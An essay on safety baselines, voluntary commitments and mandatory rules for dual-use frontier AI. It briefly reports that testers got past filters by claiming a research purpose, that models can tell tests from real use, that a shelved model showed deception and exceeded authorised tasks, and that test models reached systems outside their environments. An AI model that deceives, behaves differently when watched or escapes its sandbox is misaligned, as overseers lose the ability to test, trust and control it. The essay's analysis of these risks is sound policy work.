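# Mandatory government standards and voluntary industry programmes for dual-use AI

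## What counts as dual-use AI and what a safety baseline must do

A dual-use technology has ordinary uses but can also cause serious harm. Export-control officials have long applied the term to chemicals, machine tools and nuclear equipment. In artificial intelligence (AI), a dual-use capability is a model's ability that is useful for legitimate work but could also help someone cause serious harm, above all through cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. The strongest such capabilities tend to appear first in the models of frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Since 2023 these companies and several governments have been working towards a safety baseline, based partly on company promises and partly on law. The baseline is the minimum set of tests, safeguards and disclosures that the public can expect of every developer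 whose models have a given capability.

### One skill, two uses

In April 2026 the US company Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that can find very complicated flaws in software. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the model can also work out how to exploit such flaws, which shortens the time hackers need to launch an attack. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws. The model reads the code, guesses where it might fail, and tests the guess in the same way whether the user wants to patch the flaw or use it to break in. A working exploit also helps defenders, because it proves that the flaw is real.

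In biology, one dual-use capability is troubleshooting failed laboratory work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. A vaccine researcher needs that help, and so would someone trying to grow a pathogen for a weapon. Because testing weapons work directly could break the law or spread dangerous knowledge, evaluators often measure how much a model helps with harmless tasks that require similar skills, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Results are mixed on how much such help would benefit a novice. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but a later one found that models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially on these stand-in tasks. Some experts still regard equipment, regulated materials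 and hands-on skill as serious obstacles.

The two uses differ in intent, which the developer often cannot see. In their summary of *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager note that telling harmful from beneficial use may depend on context hidden from the company. Safeguards, the measures meant to prevent misuse (trained refusals, filters, account checks and protection of the model's files), therefore rely on clues about intent. They refuse some honest researchers, and they can be defeated by jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Testers have got past filters simply by claiming that they needed the information for legitimate research. Developers can keep some hazardous biological knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, but the same knowledge is often useful in medicine.

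US policy adopted the idea in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which defined a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data, that perform, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples included substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws. A model met the definition even if its developer had fitted safeguards against these uses. The definition is right to disregard safeguards, since a jailbreak, a theft or a modest amount of retraining can remove them and leave the capability intact.

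### Who pays for misuse

When a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. Economists call a cost to people outside a transaction an externality. Because the developer doesn't bear the full loss, it has less reason than society to invest in safeguards.

Suppose a stronger filter would cost a developer $10 million in engineering and lost business, and would cut the expected losses from misuse by $50 million. Installing it would save society a net $40 million. But a developer that expects to bear only a tenth of those losses, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation, would spend $10 million to save $5 million. On commercial grounds alone, it would install the filter only if it expected to bear more than a fifth of the losses. A government can change the result by raising the developer's share through liability law or by requiring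 the filter.

Liability already gives developers some incentive to prevent harm to others, though how much is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues note that victims can sue under existing law, but that harms from AI are hard to trace to a particular design choice and that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders and users. The damage from a biological attack could also exceed what any company could pay. Like the externality, competition weakens the incentive to take precautions, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

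Dual-use AI also benefits people who don't use it, which arguments for strict rules tend to overlook. When a model finds a flaw in widely used software, patching that flaw protects millions of people who never paid for the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) allows that automated flaw-finding could eventually help defenders more than attackers, provided defenders patch flaws faster than attackers exploit them. A rule that keeps such tools from defenders therefore also harms people. Spillover harms are a good reason to give the public a say over safeguards, but they don't determine how strict those safeguards should be.

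### Voluntary, mandatory and mixed rules

A voluntary programme is a set of safety practices that companies choose to follow and can drop without legal penalty. A mandatory standard is a requirement that a public authority sets or adopts and backs with legal sanctions. Government or industry can write the text of either, since a regulator can adopt an industry text and make it binding.

Many arrangements mix mandatory and voluntary elements. A law can require a company to publish its own frontier safety policy, which states its capability thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them, and can then penalise the company for breaking that policy. Signing the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is optional, but the code helps signatories meet legal duties they have whether or not they sign. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025.

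Courts can also give voluntary commitments some legal force. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Peter Wildeford explains that a judge deciding whether a company was negligent determines what reasonable care required partly by looking at what similar companies do. Once enough developers follow a safety practice, a company that skips it may find the omission used against it in court, even if it never promised anything.

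The main steps so far run as follows.

- **July 2023:** Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which included testing before release for risks such as biosecurity and cybersecurity.
- **October 2023:** President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made reporting to the government compulsory for developers of the largest models, until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025).
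- **May 2024:** At the AI Seoul Summit, 16 developers from several countries signed voluntary commitments to publish frontier safety policies.
- **August 2025:** The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, on transparency, copyright and safety, began to apply.
- **September 2025:** California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which sets transparency requirements on developers' safety policies and on incident reporting.
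- **June 2026:** President Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities.

### The functions of a baseline

Anderljung and colleagues named three building blocks for regulating frontier AI: a process for setting standards, a way for regulators to see what developers are doing, and a way to ensure compliance. For dual-use capabilities, it helps to divide the work into seven functions: choosing the threshold, obtaining information, testing, checking compliance, punishing violations, covering developers who did not agree to the rules, and acting in an emergency. A standard or programme can perform some of these functions well without performing the others at all.

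A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a model must receive extra safeguards. Ability is hard to measure, so the 2023 order used computing power as a proxy. It required reporting for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains how quickly such a proxy can become outdated. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improves when it spends more computation on each answer, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding, the skill that matters most for cyberattack. The June 2026 order instead directs officials to build a classified test of cyber skill, and a model that passes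 the resulting threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". This measures the right thing, but outsiders cannot judge where the government has set the threshold.

Whoever sets a threshold needs information held mostly by companies. Developers know what data they trained on, what went wrong during development and how their models scored on internal tests, and they keep much of this private, sometimes for good commercial or security reasons. Ball and Ramakrishnan think helping the public and policymakers understand the risks is arguably the chief task of regulation for now. The 2023 White House order addressed the same gap by requiring reports on training plans, on who held a model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they protected them, and on the results of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

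Producing independent test results is a separate job from collecting a company's own. Outside groups have reportedly drawn stronger cyber capabilities out of some models than pre-release tests had measured, by giving the models better tools. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. A baseline must therefore specify who tests a model, how much access they get, and whether they get it before release, when the results can still change the decision.

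Checking compliance is a separate task that examines the company's conduct, including whether the developer ran the tests it promised and applied the safeguards its own policy called for. When Bengio and colleagues surveyed frontier safety policies, there was no standardised external audit of them and no established way to validate a developer's decision that a remaining risk was acceptable. Any breach found must lead to a penalty, and to deter breaches, that penalty must outweigh what the company saved. Bad publicity may be enough to deter a well-known company, but it has little effect on a developer few people have heard of.

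Voluntary commitments also bind only the developers who make them. The Seoul commitments covered 16 developers, but others also build AI with dual-use capabilities. One study cited by Bengio and colleagues found that only 3% of 375 specialised biological AI tools had any safeguards. Statutes bind domestic developers whether or not they agree, but may not reach foreign ones. Both approaches have difficulty with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them.

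Finally, someone must be able to act within hours or days, by restricting access to a model already on sale or warning the operators of exposed systems. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after publication, so emergency powers over such models are useful only before release.

### The case for each side

One argument for voluntary rules is that they can take effect quickly. The seven companies that made voluntary commitments in July 2023 agreed to start at once, whereas the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and its duties for general-purpose models began more than four years later. Speed matters because frontier models improve from month to month. Companies also know their own systems better than any regulator does, and they can change a bad threshold without waiting for a legislature.

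Wildeford also argues that rules written in advance, for harms that nobody has studied well, can misfire badly, while practices that companies have already tried give lawmakers something proven to copy. He cites the US environmental review law, which has held up clean-energy projects, with full reviews sometimes taking more than four or five years. Aviation moved from standards that airlines adopted voluntarily to federal regulation. The US government also presented its own programme as a step towards regulation. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments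 from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The best-known early case for mandatory rules is *Frontier AI Regulation*, which 24 contributors published in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for regulation: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, nobody can reliably prevent the misuse of a deployed model, and models spread through theft or open release. They called self-regulation "an important first step" but thought it unlikely to be enough. Government would have to help create the standards and ensure that developers complied, perhaps through licences or a supervisory authority with power to impose sanctions. The contributors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, so people inside the industry were conceding that its promises would probably fall short. But large developers can also gain from rules that smaller rivals struggle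 to meet. Anderljung and colleagues called suspicion about this "healthy" and listed industry capture of regulators among their open questions.

Much of the disagreement is about whether society can tolerate learning from failure here. Wildeford, who supports voluntary commitments as a beginning, gives the example of a dam in Austin, Pennsylvania, whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. Waiting for a disaster before legislating is tolerable when the first disaster is local. It may not be with a pathogen that spreads, in which case trying voluntary measures first is a gamble. The 2023 presidential order, however, is an awkward precedent for supporters of binding rules. Its reporting duties were compulsory, but the next president revoked the order less than fifteen months later, on his first day in office.

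## Why companies keep or drop an optional safety rule

Because a company can leave a voluntary programme without legal penalty, its promises tend to last only while keeping them costs less than dropping them. A simple inequality sets out the comparison. On commercial grounds, a company breaks a safety rule when

*c* + *m* > *r* + *pF*

On the left, *c* is the cost of the safeguard, including engineers' time and any delay to release, and *m* is the business the company loses to rivals that skip the safeguard. On the right, *r* is the reputational loss from breaking the rule, *p* is the chance of a legal penalty and *F* is the size of that penalty, so *pF* is the penalty a rule-breaker can expect on average.

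### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose *c* is 10, *m* is 15, *r* is 5 and *F* is 100, all in millions of dollars. Following the rule costs the company 25. Breaking it costs 5 plus 100 times *p*, so the company complies only if *p*, the chance of a penalty, is at least 0.20. If the rule also binds every rival, nobody can undercut the company by skipping the safeguard, so *m* falls to 0 and *p* need only be 0.05. A rule that covers everyone therefore needs less enforcement, in this case a quarter as much.

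That saving assumes that a lone violator wins no business by cheating. If a company could win customers worth 15 from compliant rivals by skipping the safeguard, the gain from cheating would again be 25 and *p* would have to return to 0.20. The danger is greatest with filters that refuse honest researchers, because some customers would prefer a model without such filters. Skipping protection of the model's files attracts fewer customers, but is harder for a regulator to notice.

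Under a voluntary programme *pF* is zero, leaving aside the negligence suits that Wildeford describes. The company in the example would then keep the rule only if breaking it meant a reputational loss of 25. Reputational losses also depend on somebody finding out, so a loss of 50 with a one-in-ten chance of exposure counts for only 5 in the company's decision. Some founders will accept a loss because they want to prevent harm, and that motive belongs on the right-hand side too, though outsiders can't measure it.

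### When the decision depends on rivals

When *c* is 10, *m* is 15 and there is no legal penalty, the company drops the rule if *r* is below 10 and keeps it if *r* is above 25, whatever its rivals do. If *r* is between 10 and 25, the company does what its rivals do.

A low *r* can create a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. AI companies face one if they share the damage from each other's carelessness, for instance because an attack that used one company's model would turn the public against the whole industry. Each company would adopt the safeguard if that made all the others adopt it too, but each still does better by skipping it. Exchanging promises doesn't solve this unless breaking them has consequences, because the payoffs otherwise stay the same.

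In the middle range, the companies are playing an assurance game, which has two stable outcomes in which either everyone keeps the rule or everyone drops it. Suppose *r* is 12 and there is one rival. Keeping the rule leaves a company 2 better off than breaking it if the rival also keeps it, but 13 worse off if the rival doesn't. The company should therefore keep the rule only if it thinks the rival is at least 87% likely to do the same. If *r* is 20, a likelihood of one in three is enough. Inspectors may make such a rule work even if they can't punish anyone, because they can assure each company that the others are complying.

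Companies can therefore keep following an optional rule when the safeguard costs little, a breach would be noticeable and embarrassing, and they can see what their rivals are doing. They have more reason to follow it if safety wins business, which makes *m* negative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes such an effect in recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in this claim, and he concedes in the same essay that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

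In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development.

### More competitors and better information

Real contests often have more than two competitors, and nobody knows exactly who is ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled such a contest in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 (certain disaster if that team wins) to 1 (no risk). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins.

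Suppose skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a team gains nothing from a rival's success. If no team knows anybody's skill, even its own, the stable outcome is that each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of 1/*n*, which is 0.5 with two teams and 0.25 with four. A team's own recklessness can harm it only if it wins, and it is less likely to win against more competitors, so cutting corners seems less risky.

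Teams are less safe on average when every team's skill is public than when they know nothing about skill. The leader can set a safety level only as high as its lead, because otherwise the runner-up could overtake it by skimping on safety. The lead, and so the leader's safety level, averages one third with two teams and one fifth with four. But safety varies widely with the size of the lead. A leader that knows it is far ahead can be very careful, while two teams that know they are level will give up almost all their safety.

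The model fits dual-use risks imperfectly. It assumes a single race with one winner, but AI companies release models every few months, and a company that falls behind can catch up. It also deals with information about skill, whereas information about rivals' safeguards can have the opposite effect, because companies in an assurance game are willing to comply when they are confident that their rivals will too. A good disclosure rule would therefore show who is complying but little about who is ahead, which is difficult when the same test results bear on both.

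### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a capability threshold before the required safeguards were ready. For a while the policy worked much as its supporters had hoped. Anthropic (2026), explaining a later revision, reported that the policy had pushed it to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it deployed in May 2025. It did so alone and at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted 11 other companies with such policies by early 2026.

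On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer contained the promise to pause. One of its reasons was that the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies finished. Anthropic also said that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher capability levels. It gave the example of the highest security standard for model weights set out by the research organisation RAND, which RAND described as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

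Anthropic's central argument was about collective action. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". In the inequality, both *c* and *m* rise with capability, and Anthropic expected them to outgrow *r*.

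An appendix to the new policy reads almost like a strategy for an assurance game. The appendix covers models that can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has a clear lead with such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while the lead lasts. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will at least match them, delaying until it can. It does not promise to delay when a competitor is close behind and careless, a situation it considers likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

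Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic still commits to maintaining its existing protections on models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. But it now only recommends, for the industry as a whole, the stronger security needed to stop a state from stealing a model's weights. That is a serious gap for dual-use capabilities, because anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards.

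Williams and Freund worry that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. The pledge had raised the reputational stakes, and they doubt that a published report admitting to high risk would provoke the same reaction as breaking a promise to pause. They also fear that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they point out that a footnote in the old promise let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a threshold without equivalent ones. The promise had also given the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger very burdensome measures. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of constraints to a promise that the company wouldn't keep.

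Others were harsher. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic's reputation evidently suffered, but not enough to make the company keep the pledge. Anthropic also rewrote the rule before any model triggered a pause, which avoided the greater damage of breaking a rule still in force. Any company that writes its own rules has that option, which the inequality leaves out.

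Williams and Freund added that a company which blames a collective action problem should, by its own logic, campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation that would require testing by government agencies or organisations they license, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It would also block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a law would reduce *m* for Anthropic by binding its rivals.

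### Two companies hold back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

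OpenAI's shelving of Astra is evidence that a company can delay a release despite competition, since it gave up weeks of sales from a model it had already trained. But the model deceived its users and exceeded its instructions. These faults would have hurt paying customers, so holding the model back may have cost OpenAI little or even saved it money. Safeguards against misuse are a harder test of restraint because they mainly protect other people from the customer. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI would act if a model had neither fault but was unusually good at helping attackers.

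On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei said the main purpose was to gain time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

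Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI progress, estimated how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave a median of two to three days but suspected that this was slightly too low. The figure is small because the company's other research continues while the training run is delayed.

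Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects this rule to matter more. He estimates that if it stayed in place while AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the two estimates are not independent.

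These forecasts measure when capabilities arrive, which is only part of the value of waiting. If six weeks of work stopped a thief from copying the new model's weights, the risk of misuse would fall even if the next model arrived on schedule. Outsiders would need access to Anthropic's security work to judge whether its engineers used the time to make such a gain.

The commercial cost is also uncertain. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that they rose about 8% in early trading on the news of Amodei's essay. One morning's prices can't isolate the effect of the delay, but they don't suggest that investors reacted badly to it. If investors and customers reward caution, *m* may be smaller than companies claim when they say they can't act alone.

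One company's restraint can show that a precaution is possible and give rivals a practice to copy, but rivals can't tell from it whether the company would do the same with more money at stake. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who later helped found the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that earlier temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

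### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers slow down together by adopting common limits on capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety techniques improved. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

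Pachocki suggested perplexity as a yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as uncertain as picking from ten equally likely words. Researchers usually use the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

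*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Pachocki thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, this kind of information about skill increases the danger. Without some common measure, though, no company could tell whether its rivals were respecting a limit.

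Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to collaborate. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit, which the Japanese news site oaoage summarised in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and carry out tasks. Developers can shift the number by changing how they train or how they format the test. A cap on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

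The figures in oaoage's summary support the first objection. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss than GPT-4.5 (about 0.902 against 0.876) but a higher score (149 against 137). A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which outdid most experts at troubleshooting virology work. Loss alone is therefore a poor threshold for dual-use capabilities. Kaplan favours a combination of measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

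Even a better metric would need somebody to apply it consistently. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the rate of improvement but not the levels. If each developer measures its own compliance with a limit, its rivals gain little of the confidence that an assurance game requires. Competition law may also restrict what rivals can agree. And an agreement among American companies would leave *m* above zero as long as foreign developers stayed outside it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, American developers could lose their lead within about a year under a limit that halted only their progress.

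## How companies set standards for themselves

Developers have not yet agreed on a common capability limit, but many have written their own. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the twelve policies and finds nine recurring elements. Most of these are steps in a single procedure that starts with identifying a dangerous capability and ends with a decision to stop.

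### From a dangerous capability to a halt

A company begins with a threat model, a plausible account of how a model's capabilities could lead to severe harm. The most common threat models in the twelve policies are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks all three, and an internal group approves the threat model for each.

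The company then sets capability thresholds. OpenAI has two for each risk category. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat.

Developers then test a model by asking it questions written with biologists and by running uplift trials, which measure how much the model's help improves what novices can do. Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and also tested it on a public biology benchmark. A test shows only the abilities that testers manage to draw out, so some companies commit in their policies to full elicitation, meaning a serious effort to get the model's best performance.

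A model that reaches a threshold must then receive the matching safeguards. Under OpenAI's policy, a model rated High needs them before release, while a model rated Critical needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. The last step covers what happens if the safeguards aren't good enough. Meta's policy, for example, commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches the critical threshold if it can't reduce the risk.

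| Element | Policies with it (of 12) | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
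| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Process for updating the policy | 12 | None |

Only six of the twelve policies (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had all nine elements, and two months later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The most common omission, full elicitation (testing that draws out a model's full capabilities), may also be the most serious. If a test understates what a model can do, the model can cross a threshold without the company noticing, and the safeguards and halting conditions are not triggered.

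METR's table records only whether a policy contains an element, so a stated intention to set up oversight can be enough to count as accountability. All twelve companies also gave themselves a way to change their policies, while only eight had said under what conditions they would stop developing a model.

### One biology threshold in two policies

Two companies with biology thresholds can disagree about which models cross them. In the versions that METR compared, a model reached OpenAI's High threshold if it gave "novices" with some scientific training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Microsoft rated a model High if it meaningfully improved the ability of someone with, for example, a science education to "develop and deliver" a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

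On a literal reading, a model that would help a biology graduate produce a dangerous agent, but not spread it, is High for OpenAI but not for Microsoft. A model that helps only experts, and helps them develop a new but only moderately dangerous agent, would be High for Microsoft, because Microsoft's definition also covers experts working on novel threats. It would meet neither OpenAI's High definition, which mentions only novices, nor its Critical definition, which covers experts only if the new threat is highly dangerous.

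The policies also differ in what they compare a model with. OpenAI measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Neither baseline loosens when another company releases a capable model. Microsoft gives no date. It rates a model Low if the model offers only information that is already public, and the amount of public information keeps growing. Meta asks how far its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Read literally, that test could keep Meta's model below the threshold if a rival released an equally capable one.

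OpenAI and Microsoft both rely on the word "meaningful" in their thresholds, and each company decides what it means. Microsoft argues that thresholds stated in words are more flexible while the science of measuring these risks is young. Magic and xAI rely more on benchmark scores, which leave less room for argument. But a benchmark may not measure the relevant risk, since a model can do well on a biology exam without being much use in a laboratory.

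### From one company's practice to an industry standard

Frontier safety policies spread because other companies copied Anthropic's, and governments then asked for more. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies agreed that their policies would explain how they test their models for severe risks and reduce those risks. Four more have since joined. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, though, so the commitments standardised what a policy covers but not how much risk it allows.

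Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety, in July 2023. It gives competitors a place to work out the technical details of their standards together and can provide common methods and vocabulary, but it has no legal authority over its members.

A standard can also be based on what the more careful companies already do. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found wide differences between the safeguards of four leading models and proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that developers already use. Companies will struggle to call these defences impractical when a rival uses them on a commercial product.

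But industry groups don't always agree on one standard. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes guidelines proposed by a separate alliance that has far more members than the forum. If several standards coexist, a developer can pick the one it finds easiest to meet.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have frontier safety policies, did not sign.

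Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which asks each company to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and prevent it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
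2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people.

Recent incidents prompted the clause about hacking. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments.

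The accord goes further than the Seoul commitments on oversight, since it calls for an outside auditor and gives the board a defined role. But it sets no capability thresholds, no safeguards for models that reach them, and no conditions under which a company should stop. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do, so a developer could pass with a weak filter that works as designed.

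The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may yet fill these gaps. They left room for legislation too. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the line "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

Until then the accord depends on reputation. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were at stake if something went wrong and would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Rivals can police each other only if they can see each other's audits, but under the four layers,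 auditors report to the company's own board.

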